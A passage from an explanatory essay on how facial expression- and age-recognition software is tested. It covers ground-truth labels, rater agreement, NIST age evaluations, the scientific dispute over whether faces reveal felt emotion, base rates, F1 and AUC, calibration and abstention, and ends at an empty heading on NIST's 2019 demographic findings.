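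In *MotivNet*, Medicharla and Yilmaz (2025) tested the idea more directly. They started with Sapiens, a billion-parameter model from Meta already trained on about 300 million pictures of people. They then trained it on 26,621 AffectNet photos, divided equally among seven labels, and tested it on four datasets.

| Test dataset | MotivNet, trained on AffectNet | Best system trained on the test dataset |
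|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 62.5% | 72.9% |
| FER-2013 | 53.9% | 82.5% |
| CK+ | 80.0% | 100% |
| JAFFE | 58.6% | 99.5% |

Medicharla and Yilmaz conclude that MotivNet generalises well, because it is competitive with other systems built for unseen datasets. They also say it comes within ten points of the best systems on FER-2013 and CK+, but that comparison gives MotivNet two guesses per photo and the other systems one. With one guess each, MotivNet is 29 points behind on FER-2013.

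The gaps on CK+ and JAFFE are harder to interpret, because near-perfect scores on such small sets of people could come from splits that put the same faces in both the training and test sets. MotivNet also doesn't clearly beat older networks on unseen datasets. Suresh and colleagues' ResNet-50, a far smaller network also trained on AffectNet, scored higher than MotivNet on FER-2013 (57.7%) and CK+ (83.6%) but lower on JAFFE (45.5%). The ResNet-50 was trained on about eight times as many AffectNet photos, and the test photos were not all the same, so the comparison doesn't show that size is useless. It does suggest that the number and variety of labelled faces still matter a great deal, even for a model trained on images of hundreds of millions of people.

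More labelled photos may not close the gap completely. If Suresh and colleagues' trend continued, ten times as many training images, or nearly three million, would roughly cancel the average loss of 10.8 points on an unseen dataset. But they found the trend by combining existing datasets, and it can't continue once the remaining errors come from disagreement among labellers.

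## What counts as the right answer

Testers score a program's accuracy by comparing its output with an answer already accepted as correct, called the ground truth. In face recognition that answer comes from government files, while in emotion reading it is usually a stranger's opinion of a photograph.

The table lists six things that software estimates from faces, roughly in order of how firmly a tester can establish the right answer.

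| What the software estimates | Where the right answer comes from | How the answer can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | official records | a clerk files two people under one name |
| Age | date of birth | the record is false, missing or incomplete |
| Mouth opening | a measurement on the photo | small measuring errors |
| Action units | trained coders | coders miss a faint movement or disagree about it |
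| Emotion category | raters who look at the face | raters disagree, or agree and misjudge the person |
| Felt emotion | the person's own report, or the situation | the person hides or misremembers the feeling, or the situation does not provoke it |

A system can agree well with raters about how a face looks and still be wrong about what the person feels. The main dispute about these systems is whether this happens often. People can also agree about how old a face looks and be wrong, but that mistake can be found by checking a record of the person's age.

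### Age, a hidden attribute with a record

Software infers a person's age from signs such as creases and jowls, which vary among people of the same age. In that respect, estimating age is like inferring anger from a lowered brow. But governments record dates of birth, so NIST can check every age estimate.

NIST first tested age-estimation software in 2014, when the best program came within five years of the true age for 67% of photos. In September 2023 it opened a continuing test that works like its other vendor tests. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) uses about eleven million photos from four government collections. Its main measure is the mean absolute error, the average gap in either direction between estimated and actual age. The table gives this error in years for people aged 18 to 24, using figures from the August 2025 edition, which covers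 33 programs.

| Photos | Birth record | Best program | Middle program | Worst program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | year only | 1.9 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| Immigration applications | full date | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Border crossings | full date | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| Visa applications | full date | 2.6 | 3.5 | 10.5 |

Even these records are imperfect, because for mugshots NIST knows only the years of birth and of the photo. If birthdays and arrests are spread evenly through the year, subtracting one year from the other gives an age that is off by four months on average. That is small beside an error of 1.9 years, but it would matter if programs became much more accurate.

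The errors also need a baseline. If the ages from 18 to 24 are equally common, a program that answers "21" for every photo has an average error of about 1.7 years in this group, which is lower than that of every real program in the table. It would fail for everyone else, and the real programs are not told that the person is between 18 and 24. A low error in a narrow age group is therefore weak evidence of accuracy by itself. A later result is easier to interpret. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* quotes the chief executive of Yoti, a British supplier, who gives an error of 1.71 years for its newest program on high-resolution mugshots of white men aged 18 to 30. Always answering "24" would give an error of about 3.2 years in that range.

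Age-estimation programs are improving. According to NIST, the lowest error on the visa photos from the 2014 test fell from 4.3 to 3.1 years in a decade. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that errors were still falling among the newest entries. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining facial age estimation*, reports that the results were last updated on 29 July 2026. No single program leads on every measure, and Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, notes that the rankings depend on which ages, demographic groups, image resolutions and thresholds matter to the buyer.

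The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000, in nearly the same pose, and NIST bought 1,991 of the pictures for its test of age-estimation programs. The first six programs tested nearly always overestimated his age, by about five years. Among the 33 programs in the 2025 edition, the average error on his photos ranged from 3.0 to 10.8 years. Hanaoka and colleagues do not know the cause. Kalina may look older than he is, or the programs may respond to something outside his face.

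NIST could detect this error because it knew Kalina's date of birth. If it had asked a panel to guess his age and used their average as the right answer, the panel might have overestimated it too, and the programs would have scored well. Datasets with emotion labels get their right answers the same way. If everyone thinks that a woman with a downturned mouth looks sad, a program that calls her sad is scored as correct, even if she isn't sad.

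NIST also runs a check that needs no right answer. It uses 30-second videos of 482 people who face a camera and hardly move. Each program estimates the person's age separately in every frame, and NIST measures how far the estimates fall from their average for that person. The same check could work for an expression-reading system, because a person who sits still should get a steady score. It would reveal random noise, but not a constant error such as a misread resting face.

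The interface for NIST's age test lets software use an earlier photo of the same person at a known age. A tester of expression software could similarly supply a photo of the person with a neutral expression to programs that can use one.

### Trained coders

Action units have no official record, so testers depend on human coders. The coders answer a definite question, whether a particular muscle moved, using a manual that describes the signs. In doubtful cases, researchers can attach electrodes to the skin and record the muscle's activity.

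Coders still disagree, mostly about faint movements. Someone who wants to qualify as a FACS coder has to take a test and reach an agreement of at least 0.70 with expert codes, where

agreement = 2 × (action units that both coders marked) / (action units marked by one + action units marked by the other)

Suppose a trainee marks AU1, AU4 and AU15 on a clip, and the expert marks AU4, AU15 and AU17. Two of each person's three codes match, so the agreement is 4/6, or 0.67, which is just short of a pass.

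This formula is the same as F1 with one coder in place of the software. Recent systems reach an average F1 of about 0.63 to 0.67 on BP4D, which is numerically close to the pass mark for people, but the two scores are not quite comparable. The trainee's score pools all the action units in a clip, while published F1 scores average over action units, so a rare movement such as pressed lips counts as much as a common one such as a smile. Software is also scored frame by frame, while a coder, who sees the whole clip in slow motion, can pass without marking the exact frame.

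The figure of 0.70 also matters for interpreting software scores. If two qualified coders would agree at about 0.8 on a set of clips, a program that scores 0.8 against one of them is performing like a second coder, and a score of 0.95 would suggest that it has learned that coder's habits. A tester can raise the highest meaningful score by having several coders mark each clip and settle their differences. This is expensive because coding is slow, but it gives a better answer about the movement itself.

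### Raters who choose an emotion word

The large web datasets get their emotion labels from people who look at a photograph and choose a word. Mollahosseini and colleagues had two people label the same 36,000 AffectNet photographs, and the two chose the same label for 60.7% of them.

A simple model shows what such a figure does to a test score. Suppose each photo has one best label out of eight. Each rater finds it with probability p, and otherwise picks one of the other seven at random. Two raters then agree with probability

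p² + (1 − p)²/7

which equals 0.607 when p is about 0.77. A flawless program marked against one rater's labels would therefore score only about 77%, because the rater is wrong about the rest. A program that is exactly as good as a rater would score 61%. Real mistakes are not random, since people confuse fear with surprise far more often than with happiness. Raters who make the same mistake agree with each other, so the true ceiling is probably below 77%.

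Jamróz and colleagues' best result on AffectNet, 67%, falls between these figures. The program predicted one rater's label better than a second rater would have, though the comparison is rough because the test photos are not the 36,000 that two people labelled. The program was trained on hundreds of thousands of labels and learned what raters usually choose, without the quirks of any one person, so its score does not show that it understands emotions better than people do. Above about this level, a higher score may only mean that the program imitates the labellers more closely.

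More raters per photo give a more stable label but don't remove the problem. In FERPlus, ten people labeled each picture. If six of them call a face fearful and four call it surprised, a majority rule makes "fear" the right answer, and a program that answers "surprise" is marked just as wrong as one that answers "happiness". A tester could instead compare the program's probabilities with the raters' shares, so that a program reporting 0.6 for fear and 0.4 for surprise would get full marks. This would score the program on how people describe faces, which is what it can learn.

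The right answer also depends on whom a tester asks. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies with the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who live in small groups and collect much of their food in the wild. The studies found little evidence that the Hadza see the same emotions in faces as other people do, and the researchers concluded that people learn from their culture how to interpret facial movements. If that is right, a vendor that sells one set of labels worldwide is applying the judgments of whoever labelled the training photos to people who may read faces differently.

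### Whether faces show what people feel

To test whether software can identify feelings, a tester needs evidence of what each person felt. One source is the person's own report, which can be wrong because people forget, have mixed feelings or prefer not to admit to an emotion. The other is the situation, as when an experimenter shows a sad film and assumes that the viewers are sad, although some may be bored.

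Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed research on the six emotions in Ekman's list to find out whether a facial configuration can serve as a diagnostic marker of an emotion. A marker would need to be reliable, meaning that people who feel the emotion usually make the face, and specific, meaning that people who make the face usually feel that emotion and not another. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance predicts. But expressions of the same emotion vary a great deal between cultures, between situations and between people in one situation, and a scowl often communicates something other than an emotion, such as concentration.

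Barrett and colleagues contrast this with the basic-emotion view, inspired by Ekman's work, which holds that each emotion has a typical facial configuration, or prototype, around which actual expressions vary. They compare the prototype's supposed role in identifying an emotion to a fingerprint's role in identifying a person. By that standard, a vendor test of feelings would require two angry faces to be as recognisably alike as two photos of one person.

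*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) uses three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, to measure how reliably emotions and their predicted expressions go together. The first included only studies that measured complete expressions with FACS. The average effect size for an emotion occurring with its predicted expression was 0.13, or about one case in eight if read as a proportion. The second also counted partial expressions and other coding systems, and the average rose to 0.23. The third found an average correlation of 0.30 between the intensity of the emotion people reported and the intensity of the predicted expression. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

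Figures of this kind depend on how much of an expression a person must make for it to count. Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions*, a popular essay, reports that people in urban cultures scowl in about 35% of anger episodes, but that figure includes partial scowls.

Researchers in the first meta-analysis used FACS, so poor automatic detection can't explain the low figure. Even a program that measured every action unit perfectly would miss most episodes of emotion if it relied on a table of predicted configurations. A program that learns from data doesn't need the table and might find other patterns that people miss.

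*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* studies photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. One group of people rated which of 13 emotions each scenario would evoke, and researchers coded the actors' facial movements. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions. The study is evidence against simple prototypes, but the right answer came from raters' views of the scenarios, and nobody knows what the actors felt.

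### Posed and spontaneous expressions

Many datasets avoid these difficulties by asking people to pose. The experimenter says "look angry", and anger is recorded as the right answer. This answer is definite, but it describes what the person was trying to show. People who pose also tend to produce clear, familiar versions of an expression, which are easier to read than the expressions of people who are not posing.

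Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020) compared eight commercial programs with human observers in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers for facial affect recognition*. They used 937 videos of the six basic emotions from two collections, one posed and one spontaneous. The programs' accuracy ranged from 48% to 62%, where guessing would give about 17%, and people did better overall. The two best programs came close to the human observers on posed expressions. The programs were consistently less accurate on spontaneous expressions, though still better than chance.

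These programs are now old, and newer ones would probably score higher, but better software can't close the part of the gap that has other causes. In *The emotion–facial expression link*, Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) examined that part, using people's own reports of their feelings as the right answer. They compared the reports of people filmed in 232 videos, reacting to tasks meant to evoke emotions, with the judgments of 1,383 human observers and the commercial program Affdex. The reported feelings matched the facial displays only weakly, and both the observers and the program were poor at inferring what the people had felt. Because both did poorly on the same videos, the most likely explanation is that much of the information was not in the face.

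The same program can score 90% on posed photos and 40% on spontaneous videos judged against self-reports. A vendor that quotes a high accuracy should therefore say whether the expressions were posed or spontaneous and how the right answer was decided.

### The replies from the other side

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same meta-analyses. They argued that the association is 50% larger than a typical finding in social psychology and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of research on personality and social behaviour. They also objected that Durán and Fernández-Dols had left out some relevant studies, including those of amusement, which would have made the association larger.

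Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. Take the correlation of 0.30, and suppose that the strength of feeling and the strength of expression both follow bell curves. A program picks the half of the people with the strongest expressions and guesses that they are the half with the strongest feelings. The share it gets right is

1/2 + arcsin(0.30)/π ≈ 0.60

where guessing gives 0.50. To be right 90% of the time, it would need a correlation of about 0.95. An effect of 0.30 is large for a psychologist who wants to know whether feelings and faces are connected at all. It is small for a carmaker that wants to know whether the driver in front of the camera is angry.

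One omission that Witkower and colleagues criticise is that Durán and Fernández-Dols excluded from their main analyses the studies that follow the same person through several episodes. These studies test, for example, whether a woman smiles more at the films she finds funnier. Studies that compare people test whether those who were more amused smiled more than the others, and people who hardly move their faces weaken that link. Witkower and colleagues' argument implies that the link is stronger within one person. If so, software could benefit from it after watching that person for a while, but a program that sees somebody for the first time can't know whether a slight smile is a lot for that person. The objection therefore strengthens the case for emotion reading in general more than the case for reading strangers.

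Defenders of basic emotions also have an explanation for the variation. They say that each emotion has a prototype expression, which changes when people hide their feelings, follow local customs about what to show, or use something like a regional accent in their expressions. Barrett and colleagues point out that even Keltner and Cordaro, who work in this tradition, wrote in 2017 that "there is no one-to-one correspondence" between facial movements and every experience of an emotion. The explanation may well be correct as psychology, but it does not help the software, which has only the resulting face to work from and cannot tell when a smiling shop assistant is hiding her irritation.

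The largest study on this side is *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, by Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021). They used a neural network to detect 16 kinds of facial expression in six million videos from 144 countries, and looked at the contexts in which each occurred, such as weddings or sporting competitions. Each expression had its own pattern of contexts, and these patterns were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world. The videos showed people in real situations, and there were far more of them than any laboratory could collect. The result is hard to explain if expressions are arbitrary local habits.

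The 70%, however, describes how similar the patterns are across regions, not how strong they are. Suppose people in every region smile in 30% of wedding videos and 20% of other videos. The pattern would be the same everywhere, but a smile would still be a poor sign that a video shows a wedding. The study also used context as a stand-in for feeling, with no information about what anyone felt, and a guest can be miserable at a wedding. Finally, the network learned its 16 expressions from labels that English-speaking raters in India gave to video clips, so it detected what those raters would have seen in faces elsewhere.

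*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a newer study by some of the same researchers, deals with the missing feelings. It covers 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan who reacted to evocative clips and reported what they felt. A network measured 31 action units and five other actions, such as a hand over the face, once per second, and the researchers averaged each one over the video. They found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences, twice as many as the six basic emotions. This is the best evidence that faces carry more information about feelings than a table of prototypes captures.

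The study doesn't yet show that software can read an individual. With 45,231 independent videos, even a correlation of 0.01 would differ detectably from zero, so a dimension can be real and still be nearly useless for judging one person. To show that the software can do this, the researchers would have to report how often, in a new situation, the network correctly predicts the self-report of someone it has never seen.

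Some developers avoid the dispute by claiming only to measure expression. Wu and colleagues class their "happiness" label as observable behaviour, which is all an animator needs. The claim is sound as long as the output is a movement, such as AU12 at strength 3, or the developer says that the label predicts what raters would call the face. It becomes doubtful when the same company sells the label as a guide to mood. According to Barrett and colleagues, Microsoft promised emotion recognition on its website in 2018 and said that particular expressions universally communicate the emotions on its list. A buyer who reads "happiness: 0.93" will probably think it describes how the person feels, whatever the documentation calls it.

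Other developers accept that the face is not enough and add the voice, the words or the situation. People use context too. In the study of actors, raters who saw only the face gave different answers from raters who also read the scenario. Adding context is likely to help, but it makes the test harder to interpret. Suppose 80 of 100 people at a comedy club report that they are amused. A program that always answers "amused" there is right 80% of the time without seeing a face. A system that combines face and context and scores 82% has gained only two points from the face. So a tester should also run the system without the face and report the difference. The same applies to voice recordings, which should also be tested against a right answer that doesn't rest on raters' judgments alone, since raters can misjudge a stranger's voice as well as a stranger's face.

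Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, go further and argue that researchers should study how the whole body moves in context, because people display emotion through a sequence of movements rather than a single configuration. If they are right, still photos with one-word labels are a poor basis for testing felt emotion, even if they remain adequate for testing whether software detects a raised brow.

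### Speech

Most mouth movements during speech have nothing to do with emotion. Speakers close their lips to say "m", "b" or "p", and may press them together (AU24). Saying "oo" puckers the lips (AU18), and saying "ee" pulls the corners of the mouth sideways, which can look like lip stretching (AU20) or a weak smile.

Some of the published descriptions of the angry face that Barrett and colleagues compare include AU24 (pressed lips). A program that has learned this association can therefore detect the movement correctly and still wrongly judge the person to be angry. A speaker who says "Maybe my mother bought more bread" closes her lips seven times, for about a tenth of a second each. At 30 frames a second, the software may correctly detect pressed lips in roughly 20 frames and then raise her anger score.

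NIST's age test includes a small demonstration of this kind of interference. Grother filmed himself for a minute with his phone, and NIST ran the age programs on 1,688 frames of the video. The estimates varied even while he kept almost still, and varied more when he talked, smiled and frowned. NIST knew this variation was error because Grother was 58 throughout. A tester of expression software has no such fixed answer to compare scores with, since a change of score during speech could be a real change of expression. The video covers one man and was used to test age estimation, so it does not show how large the effect is in expression-reading systems.

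Hanaoka and colleagues observe that face recognition has become highly insensitive to expression, so talking should hardly affect it. An expression-reading system can't be as insensitive to speech, because speech uses the same muscles as the movements it has to detect.

Developers have several partial remedies. The software can ignore the mouth while someone is talking, but then it misses the smile, which is the expression it reads best. It can average over several seconds, which removes lip closures but also brief expressions. Or it can use the sound to predict mouth shapes and report only the differences from them. The last method needs some idea of how this person pronounces an "ee", so it again has the problem of the missing reference, now for a moving mouth instead of a resting one.

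The upper face is not a safe refuge either. Speakers often raise their brows to stress a word, and a program may report surprise.

To measure how speech affects expression reading, testers could film a few hundred people reading the same neutral sentences aloud, then sitting silently. FACS coders could mark the facial movements and use the FACS code for speech to flag frames where people are talking. Testers could then report the error in detecting action units during speech, and how often the emotion labels change when the only difference is whether the person is talking. For a chatbot with a camera, whose users talk for much of the session, both figures would matter more than accuracy on photographs of silent faces.

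## Thresholds and base rates

In its face-recognition tests, NIST sets each system's threshold to give a fixed false match rate, then counts the misses. Most emotion classifiers have no threshold. They output the label with the highest probability, and researchers usually rank them by accuracy or F1.

Suppose an emotion classifier receives a frame of a driver and assigns 0.32 to anger, 0.30 to neutral, 0.20 to sadness and 0.18 to the other five labels combined. It outputs "anger", just as it would if anger had scored 0.99. Face-recognition software can return no match, but this classifier always returns a label, just as a police face search without a threshold always returns candidates. The "neutral" label doesn't mean that there is too little evidence to judge, because it means that the face is at rest.

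Accuracy also doesn't show which errors a system makes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 frames of drivers show an angry face and the rest show a neutral one. A program that labels every frame "neutral" is right 95% of the time. A program that finds 40 of the 50 angry faces and wrongly flags 60 neutral ones is right 93% of the time, so a ranking by accuracy puts the program that finds no angry faces first.

Action-unit detectors have a threshold, usually 0.5, but developers rarely choose it for a particular use. *D-PAttNet* tuned a separate threshold for each action unit, anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, because 0.5 was not always best. *AUD-TGN* (2024) lowered its threshold after training because this improved its benchmark score. A carmaker that fears annoying its customers would want a high threshold, while a hospital that screens for pain would want a low one, even if both bought the same detector.

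### One detector at four base rates

The base rate is how often the target occurs. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the frames that contain the target and 10% of those that don't. The table shows the results for 1,000 frames at different base rates. The last column gives the F1 of a program that flags every frame.

| Base rate | True cases | Found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | F1 | F1 if every frame is flagged |
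|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 2% | 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The detector is the same in every row. With a detection rate t, a false-alarm rate f and a base rate b,

share of alarms that are right = tb / (tb + f(1 − b))

F1 = 2tb / (tb + f(1 − b) + b)

When true cases are rare, the term f(1 − b) dominates, because even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms across so many ordinary frames. At a base rate of 2%, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.18%, instead of 10%, for nine in ten alarms to be correct.

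Base rates vary this much across public datasets. Hinduja and colleagues found AU10, the raised upper lip, in 59% of frames in BP4D but only 1.1% in UNBC, the shoulder-pain videos. The detector in the table would have an F1 of 0.86 at the higher rate and 0.15 at the lower one. Their network scored 0.85 and 0.04, so the base rate could account for most of the drop, though the network probably also did worse on the pain videos.

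NIST's two error rates avoid this problem because each has its own denominator. Adding different-person pairs to a test does not change the expected false match rate or false non-match rate. An expression test could likewise fix the share of movement-free frames that a program may flag, say one in a thousand, and report the share of frames with the movement that it misses. A buyer could combine those two rates with the base rate in their setting to work out how many alarms to expect.

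### The dispute over F1

Hinduja, Nourivandi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Time to retire F1-binary score for action unit detection* that researchers should stop using the ordinary F1 score, which they call F1-binary, because it depends heavily on how common a movement is.

In earlier experiments, reported in *Impact of Data Distribution on Action Unit Detection*, Hinduja and Canavan compared the published F1 scores of 14 methods on BP4D with the frequency of each action unit, and found an average correlation of 0.92. On DISFA the average was 0.68. They also scored a control that marked every action unit as present in every frame. Its F1 scores across the action units had correlations of 0.98 and 0.94 with those of two networks they had trained. The control's AUC was 0.5 for every action unit, the score for guessing.

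The correlation may not be entirely due to F1. Common movements also provide more training examples, so networks may really detect them better. When Hinduja and Canavan balanced the data so that each movement was present in half the frames, the smaller network's F1 still correlated at 0.88 with how common the movement was.

The 2024 paper recommends replacing F1-binary with F1-micro, which Hinduja and Canavan describe as an average of the F1 scores for "present" and "absent", weighted by how common each is. F1-micro has the opposite fault. At a base rate of 2%, the detector in the table would score 0.93 by that description, lower than the 0.97 for a program that never flags anything. Under the usual definition, F1-micro is the same as accuracy for a yes-or-no question, and the scores would be 0.90 and 0.98. Hinduja and Canavan did notice that F1-micro gives more weight to the absence of rare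 movements.

The argument for keeping F1 is that it ignores correct "absent" answers, so a program that never flags anything scores zero. *Variable-state Latent Conditional Random Fields for Facial Expression Recognition* (2015) attributes F1's wide use to its robustness to imbalance. That is a fair reason to prefer F1 to accuracy, but it doesn't make F1 comparable between datasets. Researchers have mostly kept F1, and even Hinduja and colleagues, who recommended also reporting a measure that needs no threshold, compared methods by F1 in 2026.

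AUC is the usual candidate for that second measure. Jeni, Cohn and De la Torre, in *Facing Imbalanced Data*, examined how imbalance distorts common scores, and *Assessing Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems* cites their work as its reason for comparing three programs by AUC alone. The software company iMotions also argues, in *AFFDEX2 vs Open Source Toolkits* (2026), that F1 does not fully capture how well a program separates frames with a movement from those without it.

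But AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. At a base rate of 2%, six out of seven alarms from the detector in the table are false, even though its performance is consistent with a respectable-sounding AUC of about 0.85. A buyer would learn much more from the miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

### An hour of readings

A border gate compares a traveller's face with a passport once or a few times, while a driver-monitoring system may read the same face all day. At one reading a second and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the system would make 3,600 readings an hour and raise an average of 3.6 false alarms. At OpenFace 3.0's speed of about 26 frames a second, it would raise about 94 an hour.

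Errors in consecutive frames aren't independent, because the frames show the same face in nearly the same light and at nearly the same angle. If a program misreads a low brow as a frown in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. If the errors were independent, 97% of drivers would get at least one false alarm in an hour. Dependence doesn't change the average of 3.6 false alarms per driver, but it changes how they are spread. If 1,000 drivers each drive for an hour, the 3,600 false alarms could fall a few to each driver, or they could all go to one man whose resting face the software misreads as angry. A tester should therefore report how false alarms are spread across people as well as their overall rate.

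Smoothing over time removes the scattered errors, for example by raising an alarm only when at least three of the last five readings are positive. If errors were independent, this rule would lower the false-alarm rate of the detector in the table from 10% to 0.9% and raise its detection rate for expressions that last all five seconds from 80% to 94%. At a base rate of 2%, the share of alarms that are correct would rise from 14% to 69%. But if the shape of the driver's brow causes the errors, all five readings are wrong together and smoothing doesn't help. It also misses any expression that lasts only a second or two.

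Published scores are a poor guide to any of this, because researchers usually score each frame separately. Of the methods that *Facial Action Unit Detection by Adaptively Constraining Self-Attention and Causally Deconfounding Sample* (2024) compares on one dataset, only two use information from neighbouring frames. Even systems that take in whole clips may make little use of time. Wang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, shuffled, reversed or repeated the frames of test clips. Three of the four public systems they tested lost about two points of accuracy or less, which suggests that those systems relied little on the order of events.

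### What a confidence score means

A system that outputs "anger: 0.8" is calibrated if about 80% of its outputs with that score are right. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the standard measure, expected calibration error. The tester sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of outputs. Suppose a system labels 60 photos with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 75% right, and labels 40 with a confidence of 0.5 and gets 45% right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, and the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. An emotion label usually counts as right if it matches the raters' choice, whether or not the person felt that emotion.

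The most common remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling. A network produces a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a constant before this conversion. The developer chooses the constant using data held back from training. With raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the highest probability is 0.67, and dividing the scores by 2 lowers it to 0.51. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

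Calibration on one dataset doesn't carry over to another, partly because base rates differ. Suppose a score of 0.9 is calibrated on data where half the faces are angry, so that the odds of anger at that score are 9 to 1. Where only 2% of faces are angry, the odds before seeing the face are 1 to 49 instead of even, so the same score means odds of 9 to 49, or a probability of 16%. A developer could correct for this with the true base rate, but to learn how often drivers look angry, for example, someone would have to label the expressions in a large sample of ordinary driving.

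The scores themselves can also shift, because a different camera or a group of people with heavier brows may raise every score for a lowered brow. Hinduja and colleagues concluded from their tests on unseen datasets that the best threshold is "highly domain-dependent". Wang and colleagues' system had a calibration error of 3.6 points on DFEW, a collection of about 16,000 video clips. When they applied it unchanged to another collection, FERV39k, the error rose to 14.8 points and accuracy fell from 72% to 40%. Further training on FERV39k reduced the error to 6.3 points.

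Damaged images have a similar effect. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, blurred, pixelated and otherwise degraded test photos. At the most severe level of damage, a single network's accuracy fell from 85% to 61%, and its calibration error rose to 27 points because its confidence stayed high while it made more mistakes. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error only to 15 points.

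Training for accuracy can make calibration worse. In *UEmo-D1*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that accept pictures, sound and text. On four facial-expression datasets, the existing models had calibration errors of 11.4 to 52.9 points, and the new model, UEmo-D1, had an error of 3.9. UEmo-D1 had the advantage of training on other samples from the same pool of datasets. Across all six of its tasks, which include reading emotion in voices, its error was 4.7 points. One extra pass through the training data raised this to 10.5 and two to 14.2, while accuracy fell by about a point. A form of reinforcement learning nearly doubled the calibration error but improved accuracy by 0.1 points, so a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy alone would favour that version.

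### Declining to answer

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer dates from the 1970s, according to *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025). A developer can set the share of cases the system must answer and minimise its errors on them, or set an acceptable error rate and have the system answer as many cases as possible. Setting the error rate is closer to NIST's practice.

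Wang and colleagues built an expression-reading system that can decline to answer. Ten people had labelled each DFEW clip, and most systems train only on the majority label. The four public systems were overconfident mainly where the raters disagreed, and their calibration error reached 28 points on the most disputed clips. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on the full vote counts, so that a clip with a 6–2–2 vote counted as less certain than one with 10–0–0. Their system also estimates how much raters would disagree about a new clip, and combines this with signs of poor image quality and unstable predictions to decide whether to answer.

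Their system was wrong on 28% of DFEW clips when it answered all of them, 23% when it answered nine in ten, and 19% when it answered eight in ten. Using only the network's ordinary confidence to decide which clips to decline gave 25% and 22%, so most of the improvement came from being able to decline. On FERV39k, the system declined a fifth of the clips and was still wrong on 41% of the rest. A third dataset includes four expressions that the system has no labels for. It declined 41% of the clips showing those expressions and gave the other 59% a wrong label.

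Low confidence can have two causes. People may disagree about the face, and the system could then report that it looks partly fearful and partly surprised. Or the image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the system should then give no answer. Inoshita and Ueno separate the two by running five networks trained separately on the same data. If all five assign 0.6 to fear and 0.4 to surprise, the face is ambiguous. If three assign 1.0 to fear and two assign 1.0 to surprise, the average is the same, but the outputs differ between networks, which suggests an unfamiliar image.

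The rule separates degraded images from ambiguous faces only modestly well. When set to reject 70% of the degraded images, it kept 18% of the ambiguous but undamaged faces, compared with 9.8% for a rule based on one network's confidence. It barely reacted to RAF-DB, a different dataset, where the networks' accuracy was about 71% instead of 86%. Inoshita and Ueno regard this as desirable because RAF-DB contains ordinary faces that the system shouldn't reject, but an operator would get about twice as many errors with no warning. They also found that a single network's confidence was slightly better for avoiding mistakes than disagreement among the five, and took a fifth of the computation.

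If a vendor test allows software to decline to answer, the results would have to include how often it declined. Otherwise a developer could reach 95% accuracy with software that answers only for broad smiles.

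## Demographic groups and lighting

A face-recognition system usually applies one threshold to everybody because, as NIST notes, it can't reconfigure itself for each person. Expression-reading systems also tend to apply one rule to every face. If one group's scores are higher than another's, the same rule produces more errors of one type for that group. NIST calls such a gap a demographic differential and considers the term more precise than "bias", which has several meanings.

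### Displaced scores and poor photographs

Differences in false matches and differences in false non-matches mostly have different causes.

False match rates differ between groups even when every photo is excellent. According to NIST, this happens when an algorithm's similarity scores are shifted for one group relative to another, for example because developers trained it on too few faces from that group. Suppose the scores of different-person pairs in one group follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 is four standard deviations above the mean, and about 3 pairs in 100,000 reach it. If a second group has the same spread but a mean of 0.15, about 23 pairs in 100,000 reach the threshold, seven times as many. With a mean of 0.2, about 135 do, 43 times as many as in the first group. Because the threshold lies far out in the tail of the curve,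 a small shift in the mean multiplies the false match rate.

False non-matches depend strongly on photo quality, because a poor photo lowers the measured similarity between two pictures of the same person. NIST's examples are too little light on dark skin, too much light on fair skin, and a camera that photographs very tall or very short people at an angle because nobody adjusts it. Better lighting or a movable camera can fix these problems, but not displaced scores.

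### NIST's findings in 2019

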